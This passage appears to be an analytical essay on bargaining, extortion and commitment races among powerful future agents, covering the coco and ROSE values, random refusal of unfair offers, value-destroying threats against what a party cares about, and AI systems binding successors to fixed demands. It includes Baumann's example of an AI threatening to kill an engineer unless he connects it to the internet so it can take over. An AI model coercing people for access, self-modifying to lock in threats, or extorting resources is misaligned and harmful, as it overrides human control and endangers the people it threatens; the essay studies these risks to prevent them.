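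Such inventions can waste resources even if nobody uses them. Suppose building the weapon in the second example uses up 20 units, and B can build one too. If only A builds it, A gets 75 − 20 = 55 and B gets 25. If both do, the threats cancel out and each gets 50 − 20 = 30. Each side does better by building the weapon whatever the other does, so both build it and get 30 instead of the 50 each would have if neither did.

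The weapons also make failed talks worse for both sides. If both carried out their threats, each would lose 60 units from the other's attack and 10 from making its own. With a 10 per cent chance that talks fail, each could expect 38 units, before subtracting what it spent on its weapon, compared with 45 if neither had one.

With more than two parties, the theory is less settled. *On the difficulty of extending the coco value* (2019) shows that, for three or more players, the conditions behind the coco value become inconsistent if combined with a mild condition about players who have no influence on the game. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* defines a value for any number of players that also reflects their ability to threaten one another. Suppose A, B and C have 150 units to divide, all three must agree, and only A has a weapon, which it can use only against B. Under this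 value, A gets 75, B gets 25 and C gets 50. A's threat does not reduce C's share, but C's presence does not protect B.

### Rules that give threats less weight

Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from a short list of conditions, so any other rule must break at least one of them. Diffractor would drop the condition that an extra option never makes a party worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will give way. If that driver gains the ability to steer, the opponent can demand that they take turns, which leaves the driver worse off.

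Kalai and Kalai defend the condition with an example of two neighbours who share a lawn. Watering it is worth 1 to the neighbour who does it and 5 to the other, and the coco value gives each 3. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the other will still water the lawn, so without the condition the neighbour who can't water might get 5. Each would then gain by breaking their own sprinkler first. A rule that removes the reward for acquiring weapons may therefore give parties a reason to disable themselves.

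Diffractor's first proposal keeps the equal split of the surplus but changes the disagreement point. Each side's plan for what to do if talks fail must give it the highest payoff it can get in that event, given the other's plan. Harming B after talks fail would lower A's payoff by 10 and bring A no benefit. The disagreement point therefore returns to (0, 0), and each side gets 50. Diffractor prefers a version that uses a correlated equilibrium, in which the sides can coordinate their plans through a shared random signal and neither would gain by departing from its part.

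A game can have many such equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. One reader points out that the rule also gives parties a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. Suppose A's developers made it enjoy harming B by an amount worth 11 units to A. Harming B would then leave A 1 unit better off, the disagreement point would be (1, −60), and A would get 80.5. If the enjoyment were worth only 9 units, A would get 50. A small difference in A's preferences could therefore leave B about 30 units worse off.

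Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", which has no such jumps. It is based on an imagined coin toss that decides which side moves first. The first mover assumes that the other will simply do what is best for itself, gives it just enough to make it cooperate instead, and keeps the rest. Each side's value is its average result over the two orders.

Suppose A moves first. B could get 30 by looking after itself, but the two could get 100 in total if B cooperated. A gives B 30 and keeps 70. If the same holds when B moves first, each side averages 50. Now suppose A can attack B, which harms B by 60 whatever B does. B would then get −30 by looking after itself, so A needs to leave B with only −30 to secure its cooperation. But the total falls by 70, because the attack also uses up 10. A can now keep only 60 instead of 70, so it has no reason to attack.

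The ROSE value protects B less well if A can make the harm depend on what B does, as most threats do. If A will harm B unless B hands over everything, A gets all 100 when it moves first and still gets 30 when B moves first, so it averages 65. Diffractor accepts that threats of this kind still help the threatener, but how much they help depends on what the threatener could gain, not on how much the target would suffer.

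| Rule | A and B if A can inflict 60 | A and B if A can inflict 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Coco value | 75 and 25 | 125 and −25, or 100 and 0 if B owns nothing else |
| Equilibrium as the disagreement point | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| ROSE value, harm whatever B does | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| ROSE value, harm only if B refuses | 65 and 35 | 65 and 35 |

All these rules work only if both sides accept them. A gets the most under the coco value, so it has a reason to reject the alternatives. B therefore also needs a policy for opponents that make threats anyway.

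### Refusing unfair offers at random

B could refuse every threat. If A is sure of this, it has no reason to make one. But if A makes a threat anyway and carries it out, B loses both the deal and a further 60.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a less drastic policy in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under it, a party accepts less than a fair deal only if the other side also gets less than the fair deal would have given it. The other side then gains nothing by making unfair demands, but the two can still cooperate to some extent.

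One way to do this is to refuse at random. Suppose A offers B 40 of the 100 units, B thinks 50 is fair, and neither gets anything if B refuses. B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. A keeps 60 if B accepts, so it averages slightly less than the 50 it could have had from a fair offer. Samin (2024) argues in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* that highly capable agents could respond this way to threats and ultimatums in general. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains that the aim is not to retaliate, since the unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

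| A's offer | B accepts slightly less often than | A's average | B's average | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | always accepts | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 83% | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 30 | 71% | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| 20 | 63% | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 56% | 50 | 6 | 44 |

In the version in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, the small margin below these probabilities grows as the offer gets worse, so A always loses more by being more unfair. One of Samin's readers suggested accepting with a probability equal to the fraction on offer, which would be 40 per cent for an offer of 40. This also makes unfairness unprofitable, but it causes many more deals to fail. People already do something similar. According to *Ultimatum Game*, human subjects almost always accept half of the money, and below that they are more likely to reject an offer the lower it is.

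The policy leaves B worse off whenever it fails to deter A. If A offers 40, B averages 33 under the policy but would get 40 by always accepting. B loses much more if A can also do harm. Suppose A demands 75 and will inflict 60 on B, losing 10 itself, if B refuses. To keep A's average down to 50, B must refuse about 29 per cent of the time. B then gets 25 in 71 per cent of cases and loses 60 in the rest, for an average of 0. Always giving in would have brought it 25, and deterring the threat would have brought it 50. Random refusal is therefore better than giving in only if the chance of deterring A is above 50 per cent. Refusing every time is better than giving in only if that chance is above 77 per cent.

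If A can inflict 160 units of harm on B and demands everything, B must refuse about 45 per cent of the time to deter the threat. If A makes the threat anyway, B averages −73. B's share can be worse than an empty future only because B sometimes refuses, since always giving in would leave it with nothing.

### What happens when the sides disagree about fairness

An honest disagreement about fairness can lose as many deals as an unfair demand. If A sincerely believes that 60 to 40 is fair and B believes in an even split, they lose about a sixth of their deals when A makes the offers. Yudkowsky gives an example in which each side gets 8 if negotiations fail. The first side thinks that (12, 12) is fair, and the second thinks it should be (11, 13). If the first accepted (11, 13), it would reward the second for a self-serving idea of fairness. It can safely accept (10, 11), because the second side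 then gets less than the 12 it would get from an even split. Both sides get less than under either proposed split, but more than 8.

A commenter called Stuart proposed giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. In this example the result is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). But each side's payoff then no longer depends on how much it grants the other, so another commenter objected that even a slightly spiteful agent would grant as little as possible. Yudkowsky's version gives such an agent a reason to be fair. *Cooperative Oracles* extends his idea to several players, each with its own set of outcomes it considers fair.

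One of Samin's critics worries that real negotiations involve so many issues that the parties' ideas of fairness could differ widely. Random refusal might then waste almost as much as never giving in. The parties could waste less by revising their ideas of fairness after each refusal, but a party that does this may become exploitable again. Samin replies that an adult dealing with aliens probably shouldn't revise their idea of fairness at all.

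A can also exploit B's random refusals by making more than one offer. Suppose A first offers B 10, which B accepts 56 per cent of the time, and then offers an even split if B refuses. A averages about 72 and B about 28. B can prevent this by refusing to deal again after rejecting an offer, but it would then miss good deals with a party that had honestly changed its mind. Samin suggests rejecting every offer before the last and refusing at random only on the last one.

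The most basic objection concerns which side adapts to the other. B wants A to realise that threats won't work and stop making them, while A wants B to realise that A will make threats whatever B does, and give in. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, replying to Samin, argues that both sides face the same problem and have reason to ignore what the other would do. Targets might have an advantage if they cooperate with each other, but other differences could favour threateners. The outcome may also depend on who commits first.

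Samin advises treating an opponent that never changes its behaviour like any other threatener. But a sensible driver swerves to avoid a falling boulder, so a threatener may gain by seeming as unresponsive as the boulder. Samin replies that the driver should swerve only if nobody created the boulder to make people swerve. B would therefore need to know why A behaves as it does, and A has an incentive to hide this. No one has derived these policies from a complete theory of rational choice, and *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* acknowledges that they rely on theorems which "we currently lack the representational framework to prove".

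Refusal is therefore most promising between systems that can inspect each other's reasoning and have similar ideas of fairness. It helps a weak party much less when the opponent has already committed itself or its reasoning can't be inspected.

### Whether rivalry protects the weak

A weak party may not need to resist if a stronger one has its own reasons to take less. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people produce, such as zinc. It is too powerful for people to punish, but equally powerful rivals control other areas. If it steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival's area. It may therefore prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they don't move production.

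Suppose a superintelligence would get 100 now and 20 in every later period by stealing everything, or 40 in every period by skimming. Stealing would bring it 60 more now but 20 less in each later period. By Thompson's condition, it skims if it values income one period from now at least 75 per cent as much as income today. Thompson expects superintelligences to be this patient because they can back themselves up and have no natural lifespan.

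Rivalry between superintelligences stops protecting people if people can't leave, if the superintelligences collude, or if one of them dominates the rest. Even then, Thompson argues, a patient ruler would tax people rather than ruin them, because it profits from what they will produce later. If the ruler has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive until it pays them in advance. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome therefore occurs only if people can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave, and the superintelligence is short-sighted.

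This is a useful reply to the idea that the strong will always take everything at once, but it guarantees only modest protection. A superintelligence can take as much as its rival would, plus what people would lose by moving. If the rival would take 35 per cent and people would lose another 10 per cent by moving, the superintelligence can take nearly 45 per cent before they leave. People can move themselves and some of their equipment to a kinder ruler, but a party whose share consists of stars cannot move the stars.

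The argument also depends on the weak party producing something that the strong one can't easily produce itself. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence would leave simple work to people because it has better uses for its time. But if it could run the stolen mines with machines and get 40 in every later period, the same as from skimming, it would steal however patient it was. Most of the future's resources are distant matter and energy that no human workforce maintains, so people could not protect their share by threatening to stop work.

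Rivalry between superintelligences can increase the danger to people. If one cares about people and its rival does not, the rival can threaten to harm them to get concessions.

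## A threat to mistreat animals: harming what another party cares about

A threatener can threaten to harm something its target cares about instead of the target itself. In *Better Futures*, a series that includes Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) give an example. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. They argue that whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been part of it.

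### Why Bob loses whether he pays or refuses

Suppose Bob has 10 units of resources, each worth 1 to him, and Alice demands 3 of them. Carrying out her threat would use up 1 unit of her own resources. The harm ratio is 5, so the mistreatment would be as bad for Bob as losing 5 units. If he gives in, he has 7 units, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, he has the equivalent of 5. Giving in is the better choice, but either outcome is worse for him than the 10 units he would have without Alice. An ordinary trade can't make him worse off in this way, because he can turn it down and lose nothing.

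The example assumes that Alice has already made the threat and will carry it out. If she had known that Bob would refuse, she might never have made it, and he would still have 10.

Alice can carry out the threat inside her own share of the future, on animals she breeds there. Weapons that protect Bob's stars would not stop her, because she never has to touch those stars. A settlement that lets each party do as it likes with its own share would allow her to do this. Bob could stop her only by starting a war or by getting her to accept a rule about what happens in her territory.

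Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold something good that she could provide with few resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats, because creating a specific harm usually gives the threatener more leverage for the same resources.

Bob may not be able to threaten Alice as easily in return. If Alice wants only paperclips, he can't create anything that she would consider worse than empty space. He would have to destroy paperclips she already owns, which means attacking her share. A party that minds suffering is therefore easier to threaten than one that only wants more of something.

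Bob's values may also forbid him to threaten anyone. In the earlier bargain over 100 units, ignoring the cost of weapons, each side got 50 if both could harm each other, but a side that couldn't harm its opponent got only 25. A party that refuses on principle to make threats gets the smaller amount from every rival willing to make them. Extortion could therefore ruin the people with the best moral views, as Forethought fears.

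One reader of MacAskill's summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future*, suggested that blackmail might do less damage if there are objective moral truths, because more intelligent parties should become less overconfident in mistaken moral views. But the summary also argues that people could learn the correct ethics and still have little motivation to follow it, so Alice might accept that mistreating animals is wrong and threaten to do it anyway.

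### How moral views add up good and bad

The damage from an executed threat depends on how a moral view values a whole future. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish views that put an upper limit on how good a future can be from views that don't. Total utilitarianism sets no limit, so a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first. Views with a limit can fit the common intuition that a wonderful society around a single star would achieve most of what matters.

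The limit has to apply to the difference that our own civilisation makes. If it applied to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, anything we did would be a tiny addition to a huge total. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice the view would have much the same implications as one without a limit.

A made-up scale shows how a limit works. Suppose *g* star systems' worth of good things score 100*g*/(*g* + 1) points. One star system's worth scores 50, nine score 90, and no number reaches 100. Suppose bad things lose points in the same way, so one star system's worth of bad things scores −50.

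There are two ways to score a future that contains both good and bad. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit. Separate aggregation applies the limit to each and then adds the two scores. A future with ten good star systems and one bad one scores 90 under the joint method, the same as a future with nine good systems and no bad ones. Under the separate method it scores about 91 − 50 = 41. A future with five good star systems and no bad ones scores 83 under either method. The first future therefore ranks above this one under the joint method but below it under the separate method.

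Separate aggregation makes a view extremely sensitive to bad things. Our descendants could reach about 10²² stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if a civilisation filled all of them and used one part in 10²², or a single star system, for bad things, it could lose half the value it might have achieved. On the made-up scale, the good things would score almost 100 and the bad things −50. The same fraction of today's global wealth, about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent.

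Joint aggregation also has a strange consequence. Suppose a million galaxies of bad things exactly cancel the good things in many other galaxies. That future scores 0, the same as an empty one. Adding a single flourishing star system raises the score to 50. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe that so small a change could matter so much.

They also doubt that there is a limit on how bad a future can be. In a future already close to that limit, a vast amount of extra suffering would count for almost nothing, so even a small benefit would justify it. They conclude that the least implausible views that limit how good a future can be may be those that count good and bad separately and set no limit on the bad. Threats that are carried out also do the most damage on these views.

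### What executed threats do under each view

Moorhouse and MacAskill then suppose that carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful fraction of all resources. For each kind of view, they ask whether the future would still be "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

The table gives their answers. The last column adds an example in which threats use 1 per cent of all resources and the rest goes to good things. A future without threats would score 100, or very nearly. "Much more" means 100 times as much.

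| Upper limit on value | How good and bad combine | How much bad things weigh | Mostly great future? | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jointly | About as much as good things | Likely | Almost 100 |
| Yes | Jointly | Much more | Unlikely | Far below 0 |
| Yes | Separately, with a lower limit at least as far from zero as the upper one | Either | Unlikely, and worth zero at most | About 0 if the two limits are equally far from zero |
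| Yes | Separately, with no lower limit or a much more distant one | Either | Unlikely, and probably worse than an empty future | Far below 0 |
| No | Simple sum | About as much as good things | Uncertain | 98 |
| No | Simple sum | Much more | Unlikely | −1 |

The two scores for views without a limit follow a calculation by Moorhouse and MacAskill. If good and bad weigh the same, using 1 per cent of resources for the worst possible threats lowers the score by two points, one for the good those resources could have done and one for the harm. If bad weighs 100 times as much, the harm alone lowers the score by 100 points, and the future is worse than an empty one.

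A future scoring 98 is only "uncertain" to be mostly great because the score is calculated as if everybody spends the other 99 per cent on what is valuable according to the view. In a divided future, a party controls only its own share, and parties with linear values gain little from trading with each other. If such a party has a tenth of the resources, it may achieve only about a tenth of what it wants, even if nobody threatens it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is plausible on such a view if the same resources can serve both its goals and other people's, but they consider this unlikely.

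Under joint aggregation with an upper limit, executed threats remove almost no value until they nearly outweigh everything good, and then the value falls suddenly. If threats use 1 per cent of resources and bad things weigh 50 times as much as good things, the good still exceeds the bad by the equivalent of 49 per cent of all resources. That is an enormous number of star systems, so the score stays close to 100. At a weight of 99, good and bad cancel out, and at a weight of 100 the future is far worse than an empty one. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that executed threats "eat into" the value of the good things, which suggests a more gradual loss than this kind of view implies.

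They also say that if value-destroying threats can be prevented, trade would lead to a mostly great future on every view except linear ones. This seems too hopeful for views that count good and bad separately. By their own figures, one star system's worth of bad things would be enough to spoil the future on such a view. Even without threats, computations that suffer as a by-product of useful work could do that much damage.

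Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend being uncertain about which of these views is correct. Executed threats affect how good the future is on most of these views, so the two writers think people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. They conclude overall that threats could remove most of the value from a future of trade and compromise, or make it "worse than extinction".

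They do not estimate how likely anyone is to make or carry out such threats, and they admit that they have not studied the subject closely despite its importance. Little has been published on threats, partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge of them could make them more common. In his summary, MacAskill expects a surviving civilisation to achieve comfortably more than 1 per cent of the best possible value, at least if risks of enormous suffering are set aside, which he calls "a big caveat". His best guess is 5 to 10 per cent. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explains that the series leaves out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that neither he nor MacAskill thinks they are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

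### How few executed threats cancel a share

The formula for the value of a share gives a break-even point for a party with linear values. Suppose a party controls 10 per cent of all resources. War destroys a fifth of this, leaving 8 per cent, and the party surrenders a quarter of the remainder to extortion, leaving 6 per cent. Executed threats cancel what is left when

**r × h = 0.06**

where *r* is again the harm ratio and *h* the fraction of all resources that goes to executed threats. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so the fractions can also be expressed in galaxies.

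| Harm ratio | Resources spent on threats that cancel the share | Number of galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.2 billion |
| 4 | 1.5% | 300 million |
| 10 | 0.6% | 120 million |
| 100 | 0.06% | 12 million |

The middle rows reflect MacAskill's personal estimate, from unpublished work, that bad things such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. The estimate allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right. This weight equals the harm ratio only if a unit of resources can produce as much suffering as happiness. If it can produce more suffering than happiness, the ratio is higher.

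A party with a small share is much more vulnerable than the earlier 1 per cent example suggests. In a future otherwise devoted entirely to good things, threats using 1 per cent of resources cancel out all the good only if the harm ratio reaches 99. If a party has only 6 per cent, a ratio of 6 is enough to cancel out its share, and that is within MacAskill's range.

This can happen even if no one is certain to carry out a threat, because *h* can be an average over possible outcomes. Suppose Alice's threat would use 1 per cent of all resources and the harm ratio is 100. Then a 6 per cent chance that she carries it out is enough to make the party's share worth nothing on average.

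The break-even point is the same for a party that has an upper limit on value and counts good and bad jointly, because the result still depends on whether the good or the bad is larger. Such a party gets nearly everything it wants until threats come very close to that point. For a party that counts good and bad separately and has no lower limit, the danger starts far earlier. Its 6 per cent share is worth almost 100 points on the made-up scale, so if each star system's worth of bad things subtracts 100 points, one is enough to cancel the share.

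### Does having a share create the danger?

These losses suggest a party might be safer with no resources. Alice threatens Bob because he has resources to hand over. If he had none, she would gain nothing by threatening him, and *h* might be zero.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* supports part of this argument. One of its conditions for extortion to work well is that the threatener could gain a lot compared with what it could lose. In an example from Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a threatener demands $1,000 and can press a button that destroys all of her target's $10,000 but costs her $500. If she always presses it when he refuses, the threat is profitable on average only if he is more than 33 per cent likely to pay. If he had only $50 to give, he would have to be more than 91 per cent likely to pay, and if he had nothing, she could never profit.

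The button in this example destroys only money, so a poor target also has little to lose. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals instead, the target's small share limits what she can gain but not how much harm she can do. So the parties in most danger relative to what they own are those with just enough to be worth threatening.

A party with no share of the future may still have something to concede. Baumann describes an AI system that wants an engineer to connect it to the internet so that it can take over the world. It threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over by other means. The engineer may own no part of the future, but he can give the system the internet access it wants. The threat might still fail, because the system would have no further reason to kill him once it had taken over. Early in the development of advanced AI, many people could be in the engineer's position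 because of their jobs, votes or knowledge.

A party without a share can also suffer from threats against somebody else. Suppose Carol cares about animals as much as Bob does but owns nothing. Alice threatens Bob, he refuses, and she spends 1 per cent of all resources on mistreating animals. With a harm ratio of 5, this leaves Bob and Carol each worse off by 0.05. Bob still has a share worth 0.06, so he ends up at 0.01, while Carol ends up at −0.05. Giving up a share therefore protects a party's values only if nobody else with power holds them.

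Shared values can also make extortion harder. Suppose Alice threatens ten small groups that all care about animals. Each would like the others to pay, and a group that pays may get nothing in return if another group's refusal leads Alice to carry out the threat. This makes paying less attractive, which may discourage Alice from making the threat. If the groups also agree to punish her together, she can gain only a little from each one but could lose a lot. Baumann is not confident that splitting into small groups would work, and thinks joining together might be better.

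Some harm would happen even if the target had nothing to offer, because a spiteful system doesn't need to expect anything in return. Strictly speaking, such a system isn't making a threat, but the effect on animals is the same.

A threatener might also harm a poor party to frighten richer ones. According to Baumann, carrying out a threat can make later threats more believable and give the threatener a reputation for ruthlessness, like that of the mafia. But it also shows others that the threatener is uncooperative, and it ends any chance of future trade with the target. Baumann expects the effect on reputation to hurt threateners in most cases, though he is far from sure. Threats made for reputation are most useful to someone who expects to make many more, so they are a greater danger in a future with many separate powers.

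A share can deter threats as well as attract them. In the example with the button, suppose the target has a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of the threatener's money and costs him $1,000. If he is certain to press it when she presses hers, she stands to lose $2,500 instead of $500. Her threat is then profitable only if he is more than 71 per cent likely to pay. A party with no resources can't retaliate like this. But weapons built for retaliation look much like weapons built for extortion, and using them can leave both sides with even less.

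Bob could also keep his share but make it useless to Alice. Baumann suggests holding resources that threateners can't use, such as knowledge, instead of flexible ones such as money. A reliable policy of never giving in to threats has a similar effect, because a rich party that will never give anything is no better a target than a poor one. Bob could also adopt a surrogate goal, which gives threateners a harmless target.

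If several threateners each demand most of what Bob has, he can't satisfy them all, so at least some may carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively doubts that threateners would compete this way for long, because each new demand gives the target another reason to refuse all of them.

The claim that a share creates the danger therefore holds only if the threatener wants only resources, cares little about its reputation with others, and has no other target with the same values. If everybody who cares about animals gave up their share, nobody would threaten animals to extort those people, but there would also be nobody left to use resources to improve animals' treatment, or to object if a useful industry happened to make animals suffer.

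### Whether laws could prevent such threats

Parties could try to agree on a law against threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such a law could reliably prevent value-destroying threats, be acceptable to everyone and remain stable, so they think the danger exists even in a future with a working legal system.

The law already covers many threats. Most countries punish extortion and blackmail, and many treat a threat to commit a violent crime as a crime itself. Most also recognise duress, where somebody signs a contract because they have no reasonable alternative. But Bob can legally ask Alice for money by telling her he will be sad without it, even if this distresses her. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that no legal system has drawn a line that rules out every value-destroying threat, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to find.

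The conditions in *extortion and trade negotiations*, like the usual test for telling threats from offers, compare each side's outcome with what it would have had by default. To apply them, a court would have to know what Alice would otherwise have done and what she really wants. The court couldn't simply ban conditional demands, because even in ordinary trade each side implicitly threatens to walk away.

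Alice could change the answers to both questions. Like the factions with their suffering subroutines, she might start the mistreatment early and later present her demand as an offer to stop. MacAskill's summary mentions that groups might modify themselves to produce things others consider bad unless paid. If Alice made herself enjoy mistreating animals, she really would do it without a payment, and her demand would no longer meet the definition of a threat, but Bob would be no better off.

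A law against threats must also rely on a threat of punishment. Baumann notes that even a law requiring people to help in an emergency technically has the form of extortion, because it threatens selfish people with a penalty for doing what they would have done anyway. Most people accept such a law because it makes the average person better off. He suggests that asking whether a threat has this effect may be a better way to tell acceptable threats from unacceptable ones than asking what each person would have done by default.

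A ban on extortion should be popular. Extortion destroys value overall, so a party that doesn't know whether it will make threats or receive them has reason to support a ban. Parties that don't care about animals might also help enforce it, because a general ban protects whatever they do care about. But enforcement takes resources, and since everybody benefits from it, each party would prefer that others provide the resources. The parties most vulnerable to threats would probably contribute the most, but they may not be the most powerful.

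An agreement not to pay ransoms to terrorists shows how such cooperation can weaken. According to Baumann, all the major Western powers in the G8 signed it, but only the United States and Britain have kept to it. Each of the others could free its own citizens by paying, while the harm from encouraging more kidnappings fell partly on everyone else.

The best time for an agreement may be early, before the parties know who will be able to threaten whom. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that people may be more willing to accept a fair procedure for collective decisions when they don't yet know what they will want after long reflection. Once Alice knows that she can threaten others and that they can't easily threaten her, she has no selfish reason to support a ban. The others could offer her something in return for signing, but she would then benefit from her ability to make threats without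 having made one.

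## Two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent

Even under a ban on threats, two rivals could ruin each other by demanding too much. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda of April 2026, two AI systems dispute a resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of it. Verifying what the other system has done takes time, so both may bind their successors before either learns that the other has too. The demands then add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can lower its own.

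The two systems only need to be in a commitment race, a contest in which each party tries to bind itself to its demands before learning of the others' commitments. Neither needs to be spiteful, hide its strength or expect a shift in power.

### Why each side wants to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that such races come naturally to agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions. These agents ignore how a situation came about, so they pick the best option left even if somebody has arranged their options to exploit them.

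Kokotajlo describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Suppose A has committed to demanding 60 per cent and B has not committed. B can accept 40 per cent or fight a war that would leave it with less, so it accepts, even though A made the demand only because it expected B to accept. If B had committed to 60 per cent first, A would have ended up with 40.

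Among people, concern for reputation often prevents this. A child may refuse to hand over lunch money because paying once would invite more bullying. But Kokotajlo thinks reputation matters less when the stakes of a single dispute are high enough, and a dispute over most of the future's resources may happen only once.

People also find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. She could not have carried out the threat, but an AI system might be able to commit itself to a similar one by changing its own code. Kokotajlo adds that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people, and that they may not expect to meet many other powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. Brutal threats and damaging fights also happen among humans, especially where there is no government.

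### Why "first" does not mean earliest

The advantage goes to the side whose commitment the other knows about when it chooses, which may not be the side that acted first. Suppose A commits on Monday and B on Friday. If B still hasn't heard about A's commitment by Friday, A gains nothing by committing early, and the two demands collide. Now suppose that on Monday B correctly predicts that A will commit on Friday. If B is still free to choose and cares only about consequences, it adapts to A's demand, so A gains the advantage before it has done anything.

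Knowledge can therefore be a disadvantage. A system that works out its rival's demand before settling its own has a reason to yield that a system ignorant of its rival does not. Even general thinking about game theory might reveal what the rival is likely to do, so each system has a reason to commit before it has thought much, which is when it is most likely to make a mistake.

Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger part of a growing pot. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would do slightly better by ending the game just before the other does. Similarly, AI systems would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each could gain by committing a little sooner than the rest.

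A party might refuse to look at its rival's commitments so that the rival gains nothing by making them, but this refusal is itself a kind of commitment. In the game of Chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can't see that the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel, so the other gains nothing by throwing it away. But the blindfolded driver must act on a guess about what the other will do. If both drivers wear blindfolds and both guess that the other will swerve, they both drive straight and crash.

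### Two systems that only want to resist bullying

Commitments can be disastrous even if both parties make them in self-defence. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about commitment races and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Many years later they meet, and because their definitions differ, their commitments lock them into an all-out war.

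The two rules can divide the same resources very differently. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. A wants as many units as possible, while B values each of its first 50 units equally and has no use for more. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, since this maximizes the product of their gains. B then has all it wants, while A has half of its best possible result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 units and B about 33, so each gets two thirds of its best possible result.

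If A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B uses Nash's, A will ask for 67 units and B for 50. Each will see the other's request as bullying and punish it, even though both rules are respectable definitions of a fair deal and neither system has tried to exploit the other.

Kokotajlo worries that people might build an AI system that shares their values, and that it might then fight systems with other values. In that case, he writes, "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead." He says the stakes justify much more work on preventing such disasters, without claiming that disaster is the default outcome.

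For people, a future of paperclips would be worth about as much as an empty one, but a war could be worse if the enemies of a system with human values attacked what people care about.

### How often war happens in equilibrium

A simple game helps show when these races would be harmful. A and B have 100 units to divide. Each binds itself to demand either 60 or 40 without knowing what the other has chosen. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20 equally. If both demand 60, they go to war, which is worth −*D* to each.

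| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| **A demands 60** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets −*D*, B gets −*D* |

If the war destroys the 100 units and does no other harm, *D* is 0. *D* is higher if the two sides also lose things they already owned or attack things the other side values.

The game has two equilibria without war, in which one side demands 60 per cent and the other demands 40. But each side would rather be the one that gets 60, and the rules of the game don't determine which should yield. If they have no way to settle this, the natural prediction is the mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses between the two demands at random and neither could do better by changing its probabilities.

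Let *p* be the probability that B demands 60. A then gets 50 − 10*p* on average by demanding 40, and 60(1 − *p*) − *Dp* by demanding 60. The two are equal when

**p = 10/(50 + D)**

The same is true for B, and war happens with probability *p*², when both demand 60.

| *D* | Chance that each side demands 60 | Chance of war | Average result for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 50 | 10% | 1% | 49 |
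| 200 | 4% | 0.16% | 49.6 |
| 950 | 1% | 0.01% | 49.9 |

The worse the war would be, the less the two sides lose on average, because they become so much more careful. When *D* is 200, each side expects to lose less than half a unit compared with an even split.

Mistaken beliefs can make the losses far larger. With *D* at 200, a party should demand 60 if it thinks there is less than a 4 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Suppose each side puts that chance at 2 per cent. Each then expects about 55 from demanding 60 and about 50 from demanding 40, so both demand 60. An error of two percentage points in each side's beliefs has raised the chance of war from 0.16 per cent to 100 per cent.

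The damage is also large if only some systems make this mistake. Suppose systems meet in random pairs, and three in ten demand 60 while the rest demand 40. War happens in 9 per cent of meetings, and the average result falls from 49.6 to 27.5.

A hasty commitment can have the same effect. A system that binds itself before realising that its rival may be reasoning in the same way could estimate the chance of a clash as close to zero. In this game, large average losses therefore come from mistaken beliefs or hasty commitments, not from equilibrium play.

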